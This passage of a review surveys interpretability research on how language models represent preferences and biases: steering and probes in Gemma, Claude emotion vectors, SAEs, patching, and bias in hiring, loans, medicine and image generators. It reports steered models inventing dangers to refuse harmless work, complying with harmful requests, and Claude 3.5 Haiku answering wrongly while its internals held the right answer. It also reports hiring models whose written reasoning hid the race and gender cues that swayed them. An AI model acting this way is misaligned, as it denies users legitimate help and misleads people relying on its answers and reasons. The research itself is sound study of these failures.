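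Gilg and colleagues call the direction $w$ a preference vector. They showed Gemma two tasks, added the vector at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. At layer 23 of 62, raising $c$ from −0.06 to +0.06 increased the probability that Gemma chose the steered task from about 1% to about 99%. This worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and a random vector of the same length had no effect. Steering only one of the tasks produced about half the change. The researchers chose 0.06 as the limit after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large doesn't depend on that choice.

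They also traced roughly where the choice forms. Steering at the words of a task works in layers 17 to 26. For the later layers they used activation patching, in which they ran each pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the message from one run into the other. Copying a single layer did almost nothing up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices in layers 28 to 34, and did almost nothing again from layer 35. The likely sequence is that Gemma evaluates each task at the task's own words, attention carries the result to the end of the message, and later layers have read the choice from there by about layer 35.

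Part of what they copied only encoded a position, though. When they replaced both tasks in the receiving run with unrelated ones, the copied activations still reversed 31% of choices, compared with about 84% when the tasks were the same. The reversals with unrelated tasks amount to "pick the task listed second", since they can't reflect a liking for a particular task.

Steering also affects more than choices between tasks. A positive push at every token raised Gemma's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Yet the vector does not seem to simply control obedience, because a strong negative push made Gemma refuse harmless requests by inventing dangers, and a strong positive push sometimes made it turn down work as beneath it.

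Two results limit what the steering shows. When Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference vector from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice as before on 98% to 99% of pairs. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% unchanged. So the vector can influence Gemma's choices but is not necessary for most of them. Presumably the same information is available along other directions. The researchers found such directions by deleting the vector, training a new probe on what remained, and repeating the process. The new probes predicted preferences for held-out tasks almost as well as the original but failed on new topics.

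The other limit is that steering had little effect on Qwen. Its probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but steering with it moved choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, and pushes up to 40 times stronger did little better. That was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks, but it shows that a preference can be easy to read from a model's activations even when the model's choices are hard to change. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats this as a general case, in which a concept is present in the activations but the direction that encodes it isn't aligned with the model's output.

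### Do different personas share the signal?

Each of a model's personas might have its own machinery for evaluating tasks, or they might all use the same machinery with different results. To find out, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma six personas besides the default assistant, including a mathematician, a slacker ("effort is your enemy"), and Damien Kross. They fitted separate utilities for each persona, then applied the assistant's probe to the other personas' activations.

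A high correlation here could simply mean that the persona likes the same tasks as the assistant. The assistant's own utilities are therefore the fair baseline, and the probe's estimates correlated better than they did with every persona's utilities. The clearest case is the evil persona, whose utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's but at +0.24 with the estimates of the assistant's probe. The same pattern held in all 42 pairings of a probe from one persona with the activations of another.

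Steering with the assistant's preference vector carried over even better, moving choices by 90 percentage points on average across the six personas. It could make the evil persona pick a harmless task over a harmful one, which is hard to explain if the vector only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

In the first version of the paper, Gilg and colleagues concluded that the preference representation was "largely shared across personas". Their results don't support a claim that strong. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. When they trained a probe on one of the six prompted personas and tested it on another, its estimates correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona being tested, but at 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. So a transferred probe's output mostly matches the preferences of its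 original persona, with some adjustment towards the new one.

The October revision makes the weaker claim that some "preference information transfers across prompted personas", and adds that the picture is not yet conclusive. This claim fits the results better, particularly for personas created by training instead of a prompt. Gilg and colleagues retrained Qwen to be a sadist and found almost no transfer in either direction (−0.10 and +0.05). On the much smaller Llama 3.1 (8B), however, a probe from the standard model carried over to 11 versions that other researchers had retrained into different characters. These results differ in model, size and training method, so it is not yet clear which of the three matters.

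Training probes on several personas helps them work on unfamiliar ones. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, going from one training persona to four raised the average correlation on an unfamiliar persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

### Emotion vectors and preferences in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues built vectors for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether these predicted the model's choices, rather than fitting a vector to the choices themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the most capable models at the time, and its weights are available only inside Anthropic.

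The researchers had Claude write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "blissful", "hostile" and "calm", without using the word itself. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main patterns that also appear in neutral text, which left one vector per emotion, made without any preference data.

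In one experiment, researchers listed 64 activities and asked Claude which of two it would prefer, for every pair in both orders. They compared the logits for the answers A and B and converted the results to Elo scores. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The researchers then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active its emotion vectors were at the words describing the activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with Elo score, and activation of the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74.

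Many of the activities are plainly good or bad, so a vector that only distinguished kindness from fraud would also predict preferences well. Steering is a stronger test. The researchers added an emotion vector at the words of half the activities, left the other half unchanged, and repeated all the comparisons. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities had been evenly matched, Claude would choose the steered one about 77% of the time after a gain of 212 points and about 15% of the time after a loss of 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the shift correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences before steering.

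That last figure is the best evidence in the study, because it covers many emotions and would be unlikely to arise if steering merely disturbed the model. However, the added vector was large, at half the length of a typical activation vector, compared with 6% in the Gemma experiment. The result might also have another explanation. Adding "hostile" at the words "format data into tables" might make Claude represent the task as a hostile act and decline it for the same reason it declines fraud. The vector would then affect the preference indirectly, by changing how the model represents the option.

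### Attempts to repeat the result on open models

In the blog post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 (8B) with the same number of stories. The correlations were almost the same, at 0.70 for "content" (which stood in for "blissful") and −0.71 for "hostile", but the steering results were not. Steering with "content" lowered the steered activities by 4.6 Elo points, steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7, and only 3 of 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction.

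Hong suggests that Llama responds to positive steering by rating unsafe activities lower, and that the shifts are tiny because its Elo scores span a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. The narrower range can't account for a shift about 46 times smaller, but the choice of layer might. Hong steered at layer 21 of 32, about two-thirds of the way through, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered across several middle layers. In Gemma, steering at the words of a task stopped working a little over halfway through, presumably because the later layers had already used the information. An earlier and much smaller run of Hong's produced the expected direction for all ten emotions it checked, which also suggests that the reversal is fragile. The post is good evidence that emotion vectors predict preferences in a small open model, but it does little to settle whether they cause them.

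Another complication is that steering alters what a model writes. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which texts were steered agreed that steering a model along an axis from anger to joy had changed the tone as intended. If a model writes something cheerful about an option and then chooses it, those words alone might explain the choice.

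Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to rule this out. ("Valence" is how good or bad a state is.) They told a model that it was in "Zone K7" or "Zone M2", labels with no meaning, and had it describe its experience in each zone six times without steering. Then they ran the finished text through the model again, adding a positive or negative vector only at the passages about one zone. They switched steering off before asking which zone the model would rather continue in. At that point the visible text was the same in every condition, and the conditions differed only in the stored results that attention heads use to retrieve information from earlier tokens.

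Positive steering made models favour the steered zone and negative steering made them favour the other, in proportion to the steering strength. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so steering hadn't just made one zone's name more likely to come up. This held for five of the seven open models they tested, from four developers. It wasn't robust in Gemma-3-27B, even though a preference vector steers that model well. Berg and Kaiser built their vector from passages describing good and bad moods, so it may not be the same as a vector fitted to choices.

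They also tested saved training stages of the open model OLMo-2-32B. The effect was almost absent after pretraining and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training on pairs of better and worse answers. The vector hardly changed between these stages, so the pretrained model already distinguished good states from bad ones, and post-training taught it to use that distinction when choosing.

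### Pain and pleasure in a game for points

Earlier researchers found that some models will give up points in a game to avoid an option described as painful. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) looked for the cause inside Gemma-2-9B, a smaller and older Google model. The model had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that many points. Some prompts said that choosing 3 would also bring a "momentary feeling of pain", while others said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The prompts gave the intensity as either a number from 1 to 10 or a phrase such as "very mild".

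With no feelings mentioned, the model always picked 3. When pain was given as a number, it never picked 3, whether the number was 1 or 10. It gave up a point for pleasure 98% of the time when the pleasure was given as a number, but in only 1 of 400 answers when it was described in words, up to "exhilarating". The model seems to be reacting to particular wordings, since weighing pleasure against points would be unlikely to produce such a large difference between formats.

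A probe could tell pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first layer or two, but it may have detected only the word "pain" or "pleasure", which appears in the prompt. Bianco and Shiller compared the probe with a classifier that only counts words, which scored 0.741 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting the word "pain" should separate these prompts perfectly, so this baseline probably understates how well the wording alone distinguishes them. The researchers also tested their probes on the same prompts they had trained them on. With only about 36 distinct prompts and thousands of activations for each, a linear probe could have separated them whatever the labels. The probes could also decode the intensity of the feeling, mostly in somewhat later layers, though for pain the intensity made almost no difference to the model's choice.

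The causal tests found modest effects. Bianco and Shiller took the average difference between activations on pleasure and pain prompts and added it at the last token before the answer. Without steering, the model favoured 2 over 3 by 1.25 logits. Steering worked best at the output of the attention heads in layer 14, where the strongest steering raised this margin by 2.00 logits in one direction and lowered it by 2.19 in the other. Counting only these two answers, the probability of choosing 2 rose from 78% to 96% or fell to 28%. Weak steering had no measurable effect, and steering at layer 13 had the opposite effect. Removing the direction at layer 15 reduced the margin by 0.125 logits, and replacing the activations there with the average for pain or for pleasure changed nothing.

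One reason for such weak results may be that the researchers studied only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. In Gemma-3-27B, activations at the end of the message had little influence on the choice until about 40% of the way through the layers, which would correspond to layer 17 here. The two models may well differ, but it would be worth repeating the experiment on the remaining layers before concluding that the signal is weak.

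### Larger models and longer tasks

The case for an internal signal is strongest in Gemma-3-27B, where a single direction predicts choices on new topics, follows changes in preference, and controls which task the model picks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides separate support because its emotion vectors were derived without preference data. Gemma-2-9B adds little beyond showing that a model can represent pain and pleasure while making little use of that particular representation. The directions come from choices in Gemma-3-27B, stories in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the contrast between two kinds of prompt in Gemma-2-9B, so they may not be the same signal.

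Unexpectedly, the findings do agree that the signal doesn't seem to belong to the model's own character. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors respond to the user's feelings and to those of fictional people. When Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits to a zone as those of a woman called Maya, steering her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had. It also moved the model's prediction for a third person who had never been to either zone. These models therefore carry something closer to "this option is good" than to "I like this option", and who it is good for depends on the character the model is enacting.

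It is unclear whether larger models work the same way. Probes tend to improve with model size, as they did in *Utility Engineering*, but this didn't bring better control over the choices of Qwen-3.5-122B. Gilg and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, and such models may respond less to steering at a single layer. The other is that larger models may be able to represent the preferences of different personas separately, while smaller ones have to use the same few directions for all of them. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but steering worked on it, which suggests that the method doesn't fail on every highly capable model.

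In real work, unlike in all these experiments, the model has to decide without a list of options what to mention, how hard to try and when to stop. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that emotion vectors reflect whatever is relevant to the next stretch of text, so a single reading is a poor guide to a task that lasts for hours. Gilg and colleagues came closest to a realistic test when they gave Gemma nine long office scenarios. In one, a finance chief wanted help with an email that tipped off a friend about a secret acquisition. Positive steering at the words describing the misconduct suppressed the warning that Gemma would otherwise have given. In versions with no misconduct, negative steering at the matching words made Gemma raise a false alarm 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered a neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt. The signal therefore affects at least one decision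 that no one had presented as a choice, though Gilg and colleagues ran each condition only five times per scenario.

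## Can inspection show which factors drove a decision?

A preference vector can show that a model favours one option over another, but not which factors produced that preference. A person whose loan application the model turned down, for example, will want to know whether their income, credit score or name counted against them. Researchers have three main ways to separate such factors. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into separate features, activation patching shows which activations can change the outcome, and an attribution graph traces how features affect one another and the answer.

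### Sparse autoencoders

The individual neurons of a feed-forward block look like natural parts, but most of them react to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to models representing more concepts than they have neurons, so that concepts have to share. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo the sharing. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write it as two steps:

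$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector at one token, and $a$ is a much longer list of numbers, most of which the function $\sigma$ sets to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, meaning a direction in activation space, and the matching number in $a$ is how active that feature is. Adding up the active features gives $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. In the classic version, training minimises

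$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

The first term measures the approximation's error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss for every active feature, scaled by $\lambda$. Without it, the network could rebuild $x$ from thousands of features at once, and none of them might be meaningful. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest numbers in $a$. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, kept 32 when they trained an SAE on early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

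SAE features have no labels after training. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly. They often also multiply its direction by the model's last matrix to see which tokens it promotes, a method called the logit lens. Since an SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, a language model usually writes the labels. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, gave Llama 3.1 (70B) ten passages that activated a feature and ten that didn't, then scored Llama's description of the feature by how well it distinguished further passages that activated the feature from ones that didn't.

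The feature labels found online didn't work for medicine. One feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" fired in hospital notes on heart valve replacements. The label was reasonable for the general text it was based on, but a label only describes how a feature behaves on the kind of text somebody checked.

A feature can also fire without affecting the output. Arad and colleagues distinguish features that detect a pattern in the input from features that push particular words into the output, and found that few features in two Gemma-2 models did both. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both fired on "green" and promoted green-related words when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect. When the researchers asked for the web design code for green,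 suppressing that second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

The researchers then assembled ten groups of lookalike features and had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which feature in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that most strongly activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into. The groups were deliberately hard, but the passages, which are the usual basis for labeling a feature, barely helped Claude find the one that mattered. So even setting aside doubts about whether SAE features are the model's own units, an SAE alone yields only candidates that another method has to test.

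### Activation patching and attribution graphs

Activation patching, the method used to trace where Gemma's choice forms, is the most direct test. Researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's name, and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If the decision switches, those activations carry enough of the difference between the prompts to switch it. Patching has an advantage over steering because the copied values come from a real run, while steering can add a vector far larger than anything the model produces.

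Patching can only reveal factors that differ between the two prompts. If both applicants have the same credit score, the test can't show whether the score mattered. If patching an activation doesn't change the decision, that activation may still have mattered, because others may carry the same information. This probably explains why Gemma kept making the same choices without its preference vector. Ablation, which deletes information from the activations, tests whether the decision depends on that information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to change the decision.

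Attribution graphs are meant to show the steps between a model's input and its output. Lindsey and colleagues built them for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a stand-in with 30 million features to replace the model's feed-forward blocks. For each prompt, they added "error nodes" to account for the stand-in's errors and copied the attention patterns from the original model. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, discard the weak connections, and group features with similar meanings.

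One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, which changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

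That test was necessary because the graph describes the stand-in, so it only suggests how the real model works. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture a small fraction of the mechanism. Because the stand-in copies the real model's attention patterns, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why an attention head attended to the earlier word.

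### A hint of harm and a wrong answer

In one case studied in detail, attention heads determined which way the model's decision went. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When a sentence added before each question suggested that the user meant to do harm with the answer, the model still picked a letter, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the answers were now useless to the user.

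To test whether the hint had changed which answer the model treated as true, the researchers checked a feature they had already found that fires on correct answers in multiple-choice questions. The feature was weaker than before, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct answer than on the incorrect one. So in most cases the model's activations still marked the correct answer, but its output didn't match.

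The interference occurred in the attention itself, before the late layers. Certain attention heads normally attend to the correct answer and carry its letter forward. If the model had selected the right answer and a late layer had flipped it, these heads would still have attended to the correct answer, but they often attended to the wrong one.

An attention head scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. Because the activations at each position are roughly a sum of features, the score is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

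$$s\approx\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,m_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ at the current position, $b_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ at the earlier one, and $m_{ij}$ is a number that the head's weights determine. The pair of features increases the head's attention to the earlier position if $m_{ij}$ is positive and reduces it if $m_{ij}$ is negative.

Two pairs of features account for most of what happened. The first pairs a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer with the "correct answer" feature. This pair increases attention, which is how the heads normally find the right option. The second pairs a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side with "harm detection" features on the key side. In other text, "refuse and redirect" fires where the model identifies harm in a request and offers an alternative. This pair reduces attention, with an interaction 3.4 standard deviations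 below the average of 1,000 random pairs.

Some made-up numbers show how this produces a wrong answer. Suppose the correct option gets +2 for being correct and −2.5 for looking harmful, for a total of −0.5. The incorrect option gets 0 for correctness and −0.3 for looking harmful, so it scores higher and the head carries its letter forward. If the "refuse and redirect" feature is inactive, both harm terms are zero and the correct option wins by 2 to 0.

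The researchers tried the equivalent in the real model, where steering against the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. They got the same result when they changed only the feature's contribution to the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers. This narrower change is the better evidence because the feature could still affect everything else.

This account of how a model weighs harm against answering is unusually concrete, and the process looks little like a person weighing costs and benefits. The refusal feature turns attention away from text that looks harmful, and the correct answer to a dangerous question presumably looks more harmful than the incorrect one. The refusal feature barely interacts with the "correct answer" feature. The mechanism doesn't require the model to plan a deception, even though it would look to a user as if the model had the right answer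 and gave the wrong one.

This explanation is incomplete. Making the incorrect answer look more harmful restored accuracy to 81%, as the made-up numbers imply it should. They also imply that making the correct answer look less harmful should work, but it didn't do so reliably. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over several features and many layers, so that lowering one leaves the others in place. Some activity that the features don't capture also interacts with the refusal feature in ways that nobody has worked out. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

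The pretrained version of the model scored 100% even with the harmful hints. Post-training therefore caused the difference, either by creating this mechanism or by repurposing an existing one. The mechanism may also operate in other situations, since the researchers found similar interactions when a user lists symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, and when a user asks for a fake invoice.

### Features behind giving money away

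In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues combined sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with patching to study generosity in the Dictator Game, in which a player receives 100 units of money and chooses how much to give to a stranger. Llama 3.1 (8B) gave 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish".

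The generous and selfish prompts differ in only that one word. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activations at the last token of one prompt from those of the other, and measured how far this difference $\delta$ pointed along the direction $d_i$ of each SAE feature:

$$A_i=\delta\cdot d_i$$

They repeated this with eight reworded pairs of prompts, discarded features whose score changed sign, and kept the 2,048 with the largest scores, out of roughly 8.4 million. Next they checked which other tasks activated these features. They classed 327 as "System 1" because they fired more on quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and 328 as "System 2" because they fired more on problems that take several steps. (The names come from psychology. Zhang and colleagues say that they don't imply human-like thinking.)

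Patching showed a large difference between the two groups. When the researchers ran the generous prompt with the System 2 features set to their values from the selfish prompt, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with the System 1 features lowered it by 1.0 point, and with a random set of unclassified candidates by 0.6. Giving differs by 27 points between the two prompts, so 328 features account for more than a third of the gap. Patching both groups together had nearly the same effect as patching all 2,048.

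The tokens that these features promote give some idea of what the features represent. About two-thirds of the features clearly connected to strategy promote self-interested words such as "zero" and "minimal", and the rest promote words such as "split" and "equal". Changing the strategy features considerably altered how much the model gave, while changing features for emotional words had little effect.

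A feature for "zero" may be closer to the answer than to a motive for it. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by combining the System 1 and System 2 features into a steering vector and applying it to other games. In the Trust Game, where a player invests money with a partner who may or may not return some of it, steering raised the model's investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, or lowered it to 2.8%. The same vector barely changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, so it doesn't just make numbers larger or smaller. But it could still be a vector for "split it" versus "keep it", which would work in all of these games without anything like concern for the stranger.

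The "generous" prompt barely raised giving above its usual level, so the study's features mostly capture what changes when the model plays a selfish character. They show much less about why Llama gives away nearly half when it has not been assigned a character.

### Race and gender in hiring

Hiring decisions are a useful test because people widely agree that some factors should not count. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changing only the name to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, this instruction kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

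Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These changes produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, in commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet as well as in open ones. The gaps all favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. In Mistral Small (24B), the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the careers page's language about diversity was causing the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

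In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, and changing the name changed its decision on 63 résumés. Its written reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender. Searches of three other models' explanations, both by keyword and with GPT-4o as a reader, also found no mention of either.

To remove the bias from the inside, Karvonen and Marks ran open models on short invented scenarios that varied race and gender. They averaged the activations for each group and took the difference, which gave a direction $u$ for race and another for gender. Then, at every token and every layer, they changed the activation vector $v$ to

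$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. This moves every candidate to the same neutral position along $u$ and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. The gaps shrank to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 in all of them. Scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

Swapping the names had already proved that race and gender affected the decisions, so inspecting the internals added only where in the model this happened. Inspection added more in a variant with no names. Karvonen and Marks put a college on each résumé, either a historically Black one (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Judged by outputs alone, this preference could reflect opinions about the colleges' courses or prestige. But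 neutralising the race direction, which the researchers had computed from entirely different text, removed most of the gap. This is good evidence that the models were treating the college as a sign of race.

The size and direction of these gaps vary between language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. Models from 2024 onwards showed either no racial gap or a gap of 0.37 to 3.01 points in favour of Black candidates. The older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or showed no gender gap.

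Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked instead for a legitimate factor, expertise. They subtracted activations on novices' statements ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from activations on experts' statements. Steering along the resulting direction moved Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% up to 74.6% or down to 24.8%. Candidates' readings on this direction differed by race and gender, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly. They conclude that tests of behaviour alone can miss biases inside a model.

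Their own results are a reason for some caution about that. In Llama 3 (8B), steering against the expertise direction cut the hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, so the direction can affect the decision. Yet the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise readings than those it accepted, because it relied more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. A direction can therefore change decisions when researchers steer along it, even if it wasn't the reason the model chose one candidate over another. In that case, a racial difference along the direction may have no effect on who gets the job.

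### Loans and patients

The same problem is more serious in Tripathy and Buckmann's *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a preliminary draft on mortgages. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented applications that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, and those split almost evenly between the two groups.

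Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost nothing to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then nearly vanished in the last. When Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied this difference by 40 and added it in layers 18 to 24, the model denied nearly all of the 32 applicants with White names in their sample whom it had previously approved. Shifting the activations for denied applicants with Black names in the opposite direction had much less effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, decisions about applicants with Black names were easier to flip, while Llama 3.1 (8B)'s decisions didn't flip reliably.

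By the draft's figures, the racial difference is about 1% of the size of a typical activation, so multiplying it by 40 brings it to about 40%. No applicant's name changes the activations by nearly that much. The draft compares the result with vectors built from two sets of names of the same race. Those vectors flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also shorter to begin with. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the model carries racial information someone could exploit, but little evidence that race drove any of the 1,500 pairs of decisions.

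Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers for SAE features that differed between the groups and found none with a racial meaning. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also uses whole directions instead of single features, proposing "control vectors" to counteract racial bias in loan decisions.

A model's stated reasons for denying a loan can't replace such tests. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave real mortgage applications to four small open models and collected 267,936 answers. The models' reasons for denial matched the real lenders' reasons poorly, and often slightly worse when the application named a mostly minority neighbourhood. The audit covered only outputs, so it can't show whether the stated reasons drove the models' decisions.

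In medicine, Ahsan and Wallace did find a racial feature with an SAE. They trained a classifier to predict whether a patient was Black or White from the SAE features of hospital discharge notes, though only 4.3% of the notes mention race. In both Gemma-2 models they studied, the most useful feature fired on "African American". In the smaller model it also fired on conditions that are more common among Black patients, and on cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

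Amplifying this feature raised the share of answers saying that a patient might become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying a feature for White patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. None of the explanations cited race, even though the prompt made the model state the patient's race before answering. Ahsan and Wallace interpret the result as a harmful association with race. But the feature also fires on gunshot wounds and incarceration, so it may also represent a history of violence, which could explain part of the effect.

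The researchers also tried to remove the bias. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Setting the feature to zero cut this to 46%, while asking the model to avoid stereotypes cut it only to 64%. The researchers then added the patient's race to real hospital notes and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a given condition. The models were biased here too, but zeroing every racial feature the researchers could find changed the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. Telling the models to ignore race reduced the bias in four of five tasks.

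The feature that looked like the cause in the simple task was hardly involved in the realistic one. A model's representation of race may be more spread out when it processes a long note. Hu, Li and Gao (2026) support this idea in *Tracing the Latent Threads*. In the three other open models they studied, cues about race and ethnicity were distributed over many neurons and mixed with information about geography, language and culture. Reversing the neurons they identified changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias. However, they searched only the last four layers, and the models may well have used the information in earlier layers.

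Karvonen and Marks probably had more success because they didn't need a list of racial features. They edited one overall direction for race at every layer and token, which captures information that an SAE might spread across dozens of features. But a single direction reveals less about what the model associates with race. The SAE feature that fired on cocaine showed the association between race and cocaine more plainly than an overall direction would have, although it was of little use for fixing decisions.

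### Whom an image generator draws as a doctor

Most image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many small steps, guided by vectors that a text encoder computes from the prompt. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender or race, so the model fills them in with defaults. Over many pictures, these defaults produce a visible skew toward some genders and races.

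Wu and colleagues looked for the gender default in the text encoders of four versions of Stable Diffusion. They trained an SAE on the encoder's activations for 257,478 short biographies, then averaged the SAE features $h$ for men and for women in each profession $P$ and subtracted:

$$\Delta h^{(P)}=\bar{h}^{(P)}_{\text{male}}-\bar{h}^{(P)}_{\text{female}}$$

To test these directions, they generated ten pictures for each of 83 professions, with and without moving the word for the profession away from "male". Their measure of skew is the share of pictures showing the more common gender, averaged over professions. In SDXL, the newest version they tested, it fell by more than 6%. At least part of the default is therefore already present in the encoded prompt, before the model has drawn anything. (With only ten pictures per profession, a generator that chose gender at random would score about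 62%.)

Newer generators process text and image together in the same transformer layers, so inspecting the encoder alone is not enough. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied patching to two of these generators, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They ran pairs of prompts from the same starting noise, copied one layer's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much closer this brought the second picture to the first. A few layers had most of the influence. By their account, early layers set the composition, middle ones bring in the stereotype from the text, and late ones spread it through the image. Adding a corrective direction at only these few layers made the people in the pictures more diverse. But their measure compares whole pictures, so it may also pick out layers that control pose or background.

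*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts a sparse autoencoder (SAE) inside the image network itself and ranks features by their estimated influence on the biased content. One of the networks it covers takes no prompt, so a text encoder can't be the only source of such biases.

Few studies address this question, and most aim to correct the generated pictures more than to explain them. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) points out that the common methods for balancing a generator's output don't reveal which components cause the bias. The studies that look inside the models use open ones and concentrate on traits such as gender and race, usually in pictures of people at work. They don't show whether the same tools would expose defaults that nobody has thought to test, such as which country's streets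 a generator draws when the prompt only asks for a street.

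## What do the weights themselves record of the preferences a model was trained on?

Most studies of hiring, loans and image generators test factors that somebody already suspected. Another approach is to compare a model before and after it is trained on people's judgements. Training affects a model only by changing its weights, so whatever the model learned from those judgements must lie in the difference between the two sets of weights. Researchers who have both versions can compare how probable each makes a given answer, or compare the weights directly. The theory behind comparing answers is well developed, while methods that compare the weights are newer and have revealed less about preferences.

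### The reward implied by a trained model

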